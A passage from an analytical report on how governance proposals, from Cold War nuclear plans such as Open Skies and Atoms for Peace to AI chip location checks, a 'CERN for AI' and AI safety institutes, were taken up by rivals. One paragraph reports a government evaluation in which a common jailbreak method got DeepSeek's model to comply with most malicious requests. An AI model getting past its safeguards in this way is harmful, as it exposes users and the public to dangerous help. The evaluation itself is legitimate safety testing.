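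The Soviet offer seems to have done little direct harm, since the United States kept its bombs and would have kept them anyway. The indirect harm fell on people who sincerely wanted disarmament. In 1950 the Stockholm Appeal, a petition organised by a Soviet-backed peace movement, again demanded an outright ban on atomic weapons, and Western governments could dismiss its signers as helping Moscow. Nobody has measured how much that weakened later proposals.

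### Why equal flights were worth less to Moscow

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, Eisenhower proposed the plan that became known as Open Skies. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The aim was to make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower it was a plan for spying.

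The rights were equal but the two countries were not equally secretive. Soviet diplomats in Washington could buy detailed maps and read congressional debates about the defence budget. American diplomats in Moscow could do nothing of the kind. Suppose each country had 100 military sites, and that the Soviets already knew of 80 American ones while the Americans knew of only 20 Soviet ones. If the flights revealed half of what was still hidden, the Soviets would discover 10 more sites and the Americans 40. (The numbers are invented.)

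The Americans could also have done more with what they learned. They had many long-range bombers and needed targets for them, while the Soviet Union had few bombers able to reach the United States and return. American intelligence was overestimating how many the Soviets would build, so flights might have exposed Soviet weakness as well as Soviet bases. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, complained soon afterwards that the offer ignored forces stationed in other countries, where the United States had many bases and allies. The offer also did not reduce anyone's weapons.

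Eisenhower reportedly said later that he had known the Soviets would refuse. If so, Open Skies had a joker too, but the unacceptable part was the whole offer. Still, some of his advisers hoped it would lead to something, and letting Soviet planes photograph the entire country would have been a political risk for an American president.

Eisenhower had secretly approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, eight months before Geneva, so the refusal did not cause the American spy flights that followed. The U-2 first crossed the Soviet Union in July 1956. The Soviets shot one down in May 1960, and that August American satellites began to supply the photographs instead.

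Eisenhower's Open Skies offer may have done harm in a different way, by drawing attention away from a disarmament deal. In May 1955 the Soviet Union had accepted several Western ideas about limits on conventional forces and had proposed inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields. In September, with Open Skies now at the centre of its policy, the United States put its earlier disarmament positions on hold. The harm was considerable if a deal was within reach, but the two sides were still far apart on inspection, and American officials already had doubts about their old positions. Open Skies therefore probably did little harm compared with making no offer.

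### The treaty of 1992 and the later withdrawals

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in May 1989, partly to test how far the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would take his policy of openness. This time the offer included both sides' allies, which dealt with Bulganin's complaint. Soviet negotiators worried that better American cameras would give the United States an advantage, so they pressed for equal equipment and shared results. Much of what they wanted went into the treaty that 25 countries signed in March 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

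The treaty made the flights more equal than Eisenhower's offer would have. Each country had to accept a quota of flights and could not make more than it accepted. The United States had a quota of 42 a year, and Russia and Belarus together had the same. The best cameras allowed could show objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The host country inspected the aircraft, sent its own people along, and could insist on providing the plane. Any member could buy copies of the pictures, so small countries without satellites could see the same pictures as the great powers.

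The treaty came into force in 2002, and its members made more than 1,500 flights under it. It worked less well as relations between Russia and the West worsened. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and near the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. The United States responded with restrictions on Russian flights. American officials accused Russia of using the flights to choose targets among Western power stations and other infrastructure.

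That accusation is effectively one of capture, but the treaty's design limited the harm. The treaty capped the resolution of Russia's photographs, and by then anyone could buy commercial satellite images of similar quality. The United States still withdrew in November 2020.

After the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, Russia could no longer fly over American territory, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to do so, was not satisfied with their answers, and left in December 2021. The rules had been equal for as long as both rivals were members. The treaty would have been safer if it had specified in advance what would happen to shared information when one of them left.

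Even so, the world was probably better off with the treaty than without it. For almost two decades, European countries could check for themselves whether troops were gathering near their borders. The misuse that American officials complained of gave Russia little it could not have obtained from satellites. But satellites also make the treaty weaker evidence for symmetric design, because they had reduced the value of the secrets before the treaty began to protect them.

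### How far three cases can go

The Baruch Plan and the Soviet convention came out of the same dispute in the same year, so they are not independent tests. Stalin's determination to have a bomb could explain why both failed. The 1955 offer and the 1992 treaty make a better comparison, because the basic idea stayed the same while the terms became more equal. But the Cold War was also ending, and improved relations may explain Moscow's acceptance better than the treaty's quotas and camera limits do.

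All three cases are also famous, and people may remember them because they ended dramatically. A fairer sample would include proposals that diplomats quietly adopted or dropped. Researchers could list every serious arms control offer from a given period and have people who do not know the outcomes score how equal the terms were. The scores would need to cover every stage at which the plan might collapse, as well as its final form. Researchers could then check whether the more equal offers did less harm when governments misused them.

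Archives could settle some narrower points. Soviet records might show whether anyone close to Stalin considered the Acheson–Lilienthal report before Baruch revised it. Russian and American intelligence files could show what each side did with its Open Skies photographs, and whether those photographs contained anything the satellites had missed.

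## What happened when AI governance ideas were taken up by rivals

The nuclear cases are decades old, and none of them involved private companies selling the disputed technology abroad. More recently, governments competing over AI have taken up three ideas that researchers first proposed partly or wholly for cooperation: checking where chips are, building a "CERN for AI", and testing models in public safety institutes. The useful questions about each idea are what was first proposed, who took it up, what changed, and how much residual harm followed. Chip location checks have the fullest record, although Congress was still negotiating the main bill in early December 2026.

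### How signal delay locates a chip

Satellite positioning works badly for AI chips. GPS signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, and smugglers can fake them, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The delay-based method relies instead on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted landmark server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip can be no farther away than

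v × t / 2.

Suppose the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled both ways, so it took 5 milliseconds to reach the chip. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip must be within about 1,500 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit falls to about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. A smuggler could use radio links, which are almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a cautious inspector would use the 1,500 km limit.

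If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a 10-millisecond reply rules out the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. With a 20-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, so it could be on the mainland.

Detours and busy equipment slow a chip's reply, which can make the chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. An operator could delay replies to hide a chip's location. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that the range of possible locations might then cover the whole globe, which would look suspicious. To make a smuggled chip look nearer, someone would need to copy its secret key and answer from the approved site. James Petrie, who helped design flexHEGs, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. A government with specialised tools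 might still be able to remove it.

*The Chip Security Act*, a Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaign page supporting location checks, says the checks would locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Through fibre, that requires a round trip of at most 0.8 milliseconds, so a server would have to be nearby. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The software update might cost less than $1 million.

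The method cannot show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass every location check.

### From verifying treaties to catching smugglers

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for governments to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would compare snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's records. One of Shavit's aims was to let countries verify each other's compliance with a future agreement.

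Location checks have a different origin. In 2024 Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, designed a delay-based system mainly to enforce export controls. That year Aarne also co-wrote a report presenting controls built into chips to Washington as a national security tool, and later designed flexHEGs with Petrie and others. Petrie told reporters that Nvidia could add location checks without much difficulty. So the same few people developed hardware checks for treaties and for export controls at about the same time. "Capture" describes this only loosely, because some of them intended the competitive use as a first step.

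Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican critic of China, introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House six days later. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House told the government to explore location checks too. The Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, is linked to the Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs. The idea came from people worried about catastrophic AI, and it reached Congress with support from some of them and from politicians mainly concerned about China.

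Even without the governance proposals, American officials had good reasons to look for a way to track chips. AI Frontiers reported an estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled chips into China in 2024, although the true figure could have been anywhere from tens of thousands to a million. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers, which required no new chip features.

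### What the Chip Security Act would require

The original bill gave the government 180 days to put the checks in place. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version its House sponsor offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, allows a year. The Secretary of Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. After that, any advanced data-centre chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted it.

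The mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The text lists periodic inspections or stocktaking, statements from an American-run company that it still controls its chips, location checks using a landmark server, and any other method the Secretary finds convincing. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, and could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too much and certain other conditions were met.

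Stronger mechanisms could follow, but slowly. If the president signed the bill on the last day of 2026, the first rules would be due by the end of 2027 and the first study of possible improvements by the end of 2028. The government would then have two more years to make any improvements compulsory.

Nothing in the text would give China the same information about American chips. The text states that the section should not be read as an instruction to the Secretary to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. The Secretary could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and add any country to the list of forbidden destinations.

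The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March, and by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A month later, senators were considering adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to their defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

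Concern about smuggling gave the bills much of their late momentum. *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, from Talking Points Memo, describes growing anger in both parties at Nvidia over a controversy involving Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chair, Scott, saying there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wanted to rein in AI development generally but agreed that American chips should be kept from the Chinese military. Both would very likely have pursued the subject even if nobody had ever proposed verifying an AI treaty.

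### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters say the bill would not let Washington turn off foreign chips. The Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. As evidence, it quotes a clause about mechanisms that might hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip works).

Under Huizenga's text, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require such mechanisms, but this is not a plain ban on them. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other powers to enforce export controls, and the later studies would look at ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips. Lawyers might disagree about whether the Secretary could use any of this to require an off-switch.

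The Action Fund's claims about the technology are better supported. Software can time a signal without being able to stop the chip or read its data. The Action Fund also says that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but the June text would also let the Secretary check locations directly and keep the record of chips and users. The bill could have prohibited remote shutdown outright and limited what the government could collect with very little harm to its anti-smuggling aims. Those provisions would also have given foreign buyers a stronger guarantee than a campaign's assurance.

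### Objections from industry and from supporters of control

Chip companies objected mainly to the cost and the loss of foreign customers' trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in the bill and said Nvidia had put nothing in writing. Still, AI Frontiers had reported in 2025 that Nvidia acknowledged such a system was technically feasible.

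The commercial objection is harder to dismiss. Foreign governments that distrust monitored chips may buy from Huawei or another Chinese company, which would leave fewer chips for the United States to monitor. Supporters reply that monitoring would let Washington approve more chip sales to countries it now considers risky. Huizenga's text partly supports this, because it calls for the Secretary to recommend looser export rules for chips with the monitoring mechanisms.

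Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to move the evidence. This would matter even more for a treaty, because a government could hide a few hundred thousand chips for a secret training run, while a company evading an export rule might hide a few hundred.

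### China's questions about the H20

The H20 is a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules on exports to China. The United States blocked its sale in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow sales again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and to provide documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

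Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and a few days later published a longer statement against both backdoors and kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had either. A location check that reports to a known server is not a backdoor in the usual sense of a hidden way in, but a Chinese official could still be worried by it. The American bill proposed using chips sold abroad to help enforce American rules, and the official could reasonably wonder what else the chips might be used for next.

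The summons is the best evidence that one-sided use of location checks affected Chinese thinking, because the regulator itself made the connection. Its effect on chip sales is less clear. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks, but the *Financial Times* reported that senior leaders had been insulted by remarks from Howard Lutnick, the American Commerce Secretary, about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing also wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and a warning about backdoors served that purpose whether or not the regulator believed it. China may therefore have captured the security argument, as American politicians captured the location check.

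### What one-sided use has done for a joint scheme

Location checks are now in use on a large scale, even though the bill has not passed. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays to help judge whether they are where they should be. Three days after the announcement, Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, though in 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national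 security*).

No treaty project has tested location checks on anything like this scale. A joint scheme could learn from Nvidia's experience with false alarms, broken connections and attempts to cheat. The bill might add money for better technology, since its annual studies would have to estimate the cost of defeating the checks at scale. Three companies that develop location tracking, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 to support the bill and acknowledged that they would profit from it, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency relaying an NBC report.

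But export enforcement has mostly paid for the cheap part of a joint scheme. If the software costs less than $1 million, two governments that wanted such a scheme could easily have bought it themselves, though Nvidia's willingness to install it would have been harder to get. The expensive parts include tamper-resistant hardware, servers that both countries trust, and checks on Chinese-made chips. Fleet Intelligence provides none of these, and the bill does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to chips.

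The effect on a joint scheme therefore depends on how much trust the one-sided version has destroyed and how much technology it has supplied. In an invented example, a joint scheme needs both Chinese acceptance, with a chance of 25%, and technology that is ready in time, with a chance of 40%. Its overall chance is

0.25 × 0.40 = 10%.

Suppose one-sided use raises the second figure to 60%. The overall chance then rises to 12% if Chinese acceptance falls only to 20%, but drops to 9% if acceptance falls to 15%. It stays the same if acceptance falls by a third, to just under 17%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the gain in technology looks modest, and the summons shows some loss of trust. On balance, one-sided use has probably made China less willing to accept checks inside American-designed chips. It has done less to discredit network taps and power sensors, which sit outside the chip.

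### "CERN for AI", from shared laboratory to European build-up

CERN lets many countries share physics machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an AI project on the same model, in which researchers from many countries would work on problems that universities and companies were neglecting. Later versions put more weight on safety. In some, an international laboratory would study dangerous systems under common rules, so that no country or company needed to race to build them first.

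A European version appeared almost as early. From 2018 the researchers behind CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, asked for a large shared facility that would also help Europe keep up with the United States and China. In 2023 LAION, a German non-profit that publishes AI training data, called for a publicly funded international computing centre with about 100,000 AI chips, where researchers could build large open models and study their safety. Years before the European Commission made the phrase official, "CERN for AI" could therefore mean a way to avoid a race or to help Europe join one.

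In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. It included €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training very large models. She called this partnership between governments and companies "akin to a CERN for AI" and said it would let European scientists and companies develop the most advanced models.

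The European Commission kept the idea of sharing expensive equipment, since smaller companies and universities were supposed to get access too. But the project was for Europe, its purpose was partly commercial, and companies could keep what they made there. It did not give American or Chinese scientists a common laboratory, and it placed no limit on what anyone could build. CERN also had a competitive side, because its founders wanted to stop European scientists from leaving for the United States, so the Commission's project departs mainly from the versions of the idea that were meant to replace a race.

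The spending would probably have happened without the phrase. The Commission was already setting up smaller "AI factories" around public supercomputers. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology. Three weeks before von der Leyen's speech, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres.

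The added danger also looks small. Elon Musk's company xAI had put 100,000 chips in one cluster in 2024, so a gigafactory of the planned size would not have put Europe ahead. A more plausible harm would be that ministers came to think Europe already had its CERN for AI and stopped listening to people who wanted an international one, but there is little sign of this so far. In November 2025 the Commission launched a pilot project, RAISE, to pool resources for the use of AI in science. It was much smaller than the gigafactories and had little to do with restraining rivals, but it shows that some interest in shared research remained despite the gigafactories.

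### Safety institutes and tests of a rival's models

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit. The institutes would test advanced models, develop better tests and share some of the results. In November 2024 the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. China had attended the summit but did not belong to the network, which was made up of friendly governments from the start.

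In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The renaming changed the institute's stated purpose more than its technical work. That July the institute announced a £15 million international fund for research on keeping AI under human control, with Canada's institute among its partners. The new name may have made AI safety sound more like national defence, but it did not turn the institute against a particular rival.

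The American change went further. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included assessing the AI systems of "adversaries", looking for backdoors in foreign models, and protecting American companies from what he considered unnecessary foreign regulation. The AI Action Plan then added a study of whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

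The centre published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. When evaluators used a common method of getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models were less capable and more likely to repeat misleading official Chinese narratives. Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and warned against relying on foreign AI. The centre later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

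Parts of the DeepSeek evaluation would fit easily into a cooperative scheme. Any government could ask American and Chinese models the same dangerous questions and compare the answers, and DeepSeek could use the result to improve its safeguards. The test of political narratives was less even-handed. The centre also ran it on American models but did not publish a matching test for misleading narratives from the American government, and a joint scheme would need to include both tests or neither.

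A public body created to make AI safer has produced evidence that a US cabinet secretary used to promote American products. Whether this made Chinese developers less willing to cooperate is unproven. They had not been sharing private test results with the American institute, and the US government would have had reasons to examine DeepSeek whatever the institute was called. The Biden administration had already given the institute a part in national security testing in 2024. The publication probably did some good, because users in every country learned about weaknesses in models they could download.

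The larger risk is to later cooperation. Scott Bessent expected the US–China dialogue to include an exchange of testing methods. If American officials brought the centre into that exchange, Chinese officials could fear that anything they revealed would appear in the next unfavourable comparison. Agreeing on what each side may publish would help, as would giving the joint tests to an organisation with no duty to promote either country's companies.

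### Evidence that could settle the question

Competitive use is well documented in all three cases, but the harm to cooperation is mostly inferred. To test that inference, researchers need cases where someone who would have cooperated refused because of the capture, or signs that no such person existed. More records of what politicians said would not help much.

| Idea | Plausible harm | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that it did not |
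|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | China refuses such checks even when they apply to both sides | Negotiators accept taps or sensors but reject location checks because of American export controls | They reject every kind of check for the same older reasons, or accept location checks run jointly |
| "CERN for AI" | The European build-up took support from an international laboratory | Budget drafts show money moving away from shared research, or officials turn down a laboratory because gigafactories exist | Drafts show that the Commission settled the spending before anyone added the phrase |
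| AI safety institutes | Chinese developers avoid joint tests for fear of hostile publicity | Developers who had been preparing to share results withdraw after the DeepSeek evaluation | They had no such plans, or exchanges continue at the same rate |

Commission documents may become public within a few years, and former officials might discuss them sooner. Chinese decisions will be harder to study. Interviews with Chinese researchers could help if interviewers asked when each person's opinion changed, without first mentioning the Chip Security Act or the DeepSeek evaluation. Even then, people may cite a recent American insult as the reason for a position they already held.

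As with the nuclear cases, a fair study would also include proposals that governments ignored. It would need to compare how trust and funding changed in each group, since shifts in relations between the United States and China could also have caused those changes.

Washington could test how much damage the one-sided version of chip location checks did by offering to put some American data centres under the same checks, using servers that both countries had inspected. If China agreed to a small trial, the damage would have been less than the H20 dispute suggests. A refusal would be harder to interpret, unless China was willing to try another kind of check.

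## Whether shared benefits spread dangerous capability

Rivals that share AI benefits to win allies may share more than they otherwise would, so poorer countries could gain even from a captured proposal. But this helps only if recipients cannot turn what they receive into weapons and the rivals do not drop safety conditions to outdo each other. Nuclear technology is the best historical test, because the United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades to supply it.

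### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The idea became known as Atoms for Peace. Eisenhower hoped it would build trust, but two days later he also wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

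The shared stockpile never amounted to much. By the time the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union were already supplying other countries directly. Congress had changed the law in 1954 to allow this, and the following year a laboratory near Chicago opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers. In January 1955 the Soviet Union offered reactors and training to China and several Eastern European countries. At a conference in Geneva that August, the United States displayed a working reactor, and scientists from several countries published research that had been secret, including ways to extract plutonium from used fuel.

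The rivalry did make both sides generous. Within a few years the United States had agreements with dozens of countries, and it supplied a research reactor to the Belgian Congo, which had little use for one. The Soviet Union supplied reactors to Egypt, Iraq and North Korea.

Under early American nuclear agreements, recipients promised to use the technology peacefully and let American inspectors in. They leased their fuel, had to return it after use, and could not have uranium enriched above 20%, well below what bomb designers want. The United States and the Soviet Union later exported research fuel enriched to 80% or more, which could be used in a bomb. Competition explains this change only in part, because scientists wanted the fuel to make their reactors perform better. Competition probably did more to delay international inspection. The IAEA's first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only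 small reactors that a government had agreed to place under them, and the Soviet Union joined India in opposing even these until about 1963.

### India's Canadian reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to build India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, under an aid programme meant partly to keep Asian countries from turning communist. The United States supplied its heavy water. India promised both countries that it would use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but neither had the right to inspect it. India also insisted on making fuel from its own uranium, so no supplier could demand the used fuel back.

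CIRUS started up in 1960 and could produce 40 megawatts of heat. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt it runs for a day. If CIRUS ran at full power two days in three, it would make

40 × 365 × 2/3 ≈ 9,700 grams a year.

India had more trouble with the reactor than that, but it needed only about six kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. In the mid-1960s it opened a plant to separate the plutonium, drawing on published American methods. More than a thousand of its scientists trained or worked at American nuclear facilities before 1974. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium. The government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking its promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

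The remaining harm is the time that CIRUS saved India. India had able physicists and could have bought a reactor elsewhere or built one. It completed its own larger reactor of the same kind in 1985, 11 years after the test, and would surely have worked faster without CIRUS. So Canada's gift may have brought the Indian bomb forward by several years, but it did not create India's interest in one. That interest grew after China defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964.

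The test also led the suppliers to stop undercutting one another. From 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters met in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales, which they published in 1978. Rivals can agree on minimum conditions, but these suppliers took more than twenty years to do so and needed a shock.

### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear aid generally leads to weapons, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, allowing for other influences such as military disputes. Countries that had received more civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to end up with a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even research reactors and training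 raised the risk. Fuhrmann argued that such help makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, which tempts leaders who already feel threatened.

Critics doubted that civilian help was the cause. A government that wants a bomb has a reason to ask for reactors, so the desire may come before the aid. Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate 2009 article, Fuhrmann found that they favour allies and the enemies of their enemies. Such countries often have dangerous neighbours and their own reasons to want a bomb. Matthew Kroenig, who debated the findings with Fuhrmann in *International Security* in 2010, attributed the danger to "sensitive" assistance, meaning bomb designs, weapons material or plants that can make it. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's finding (2014) falls between Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's. Countries that received IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which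 includes enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

In *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), Mark Bell tested many of the factors that earlier studies had linked to the spread of nuclear weapons and found that few held up when the statistical model changed. There are so few weapons programmes to study that changing the start date assigned to one or two can alter a result.

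In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. Only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began pursuing a bomb after starting an energy programme. Miller accepted that such programmes make a bomb technically easier to build, but argued that they also attract foreign attention and make sanctions more painful. In the mid-1970s, for example, the United States threatened to withhold support for South Korea's power reactors, and South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant.

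Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which could cover anything from a training course to a power station. Miller counted countries that were running or building a power reactor. CIRUS was a research reactor, so it would not by itself make India an energy country under Miller's definition, but the power station India had begun building by the mid-1960s would. Israel made its bomb with a reactor bought from France and has never had a nuclear power station, so it does not count as a case of energy leading to weapons.

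Both findings can also be true at once, because countries so rarely start weapons programmes. Suppose civilian help doubles a country's yearly chance of starting one from 0.2% to 0.4% (invented figures). Over 20 years, its chance rises from about 4% to about 8%, but more than nine in ten recipients still don't start a programme in that time. How much the increase matters depends on how much harm one more nuclear power could do.

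The evidence best fits a distinction between kinds of help. Selling a nuclear power station that depends on foreign fuel and inspectors gives the supplier leverage over the buyer. The supplier gains no such leverage by providing the knowledge and equipment for the hardest step towards a bomb, and no one can take that help back.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

A promise to share can also be too weak to affect anyone's behaviour. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme to build a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop the surviving Soviet missiles. Reagan offered to share the technology, and he repeated the offer to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev said he could not take it seriously because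 the Americans would not even share oil equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery.

Reagan may well have meant his offer to share the shield, but he would leave office in January 1989, long before it could be ready, and a later president would have had strong reason not to share it. Explaining how the shield worked would also have shown Soviet engineers how to get past it. The Soviet Union would also have had to accept limits on its missiles well before it received anything.

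Suppose, using invented figures, that the Soviet Union would lose 40 units by accepting those limits and gain 100 from a shield of its own. It should accept only if it thinks the chance of receiving the shield is above 40%. Splitting the exchange into ten equal steps would leave that threshold unchanged, but the Soviet Union would risk only 4 units before finding out whether the United States kept its word. The United States had nothing to hand over in 1986, so it could not have offered such steps.

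The offer did little harm. The summit failed because Reagan refused to confine testing to laboratories for ten years, but the two governments agreed the following year to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. Plans to build powerful AI first and share its benefits afterwards, such as Amodei's entente strategy, invite the same disbelief. A government that restricts its rival's access to chips today will struggle to convince that rival it will share something far more valuable later.

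### What the United States offers

The American AI exports programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, helps companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). Each group of companies had to offer a full package, including chips, data services, models, security and applications. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technology, as the law firm Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains.

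On 16 November 2026 Commerce named the first 33 groups. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal. But selection brings government help, not a contract (IANS, 2026, *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push*), so by the end of November the programme had mainly produced a list of approved sellers.

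The programme is openly competitive. The order behind it is meant to "secure our continued technological dominance", as CyberScoop quotes it, and a Commerce official called the effort "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that they had too few staff to carry out the programme. Buyers pay for what they get, so any generosity consists of attention from diplomats and perhaps cheaper loans. If the government mostly backs deals that companies would have made anyway, the programme will add little benefit and little danger.

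The safeguards come mostly from ordinary export law, which packages must obey. They focus more on who receives the technology and whether it might reach China than on whether the buyer tests its models for dangerous abilities. Competition has already loosened some of them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped chip sales to most countries and let companies exceed the caps if they met security standards. Microsoft objected that the rule would push customers towards Chinese suppliers, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. Individual licences can still carry conditions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, which both promised to meet security and reporting requirements.

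### What China offers

China's official offer is smaller and costs recipients less. In July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, centres for applying AI in six groups of countries, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). If 100 countries shared the course places equally, each could send ten people a year. That would be useful, but India sent more people than that each year to American nuclear facilities.

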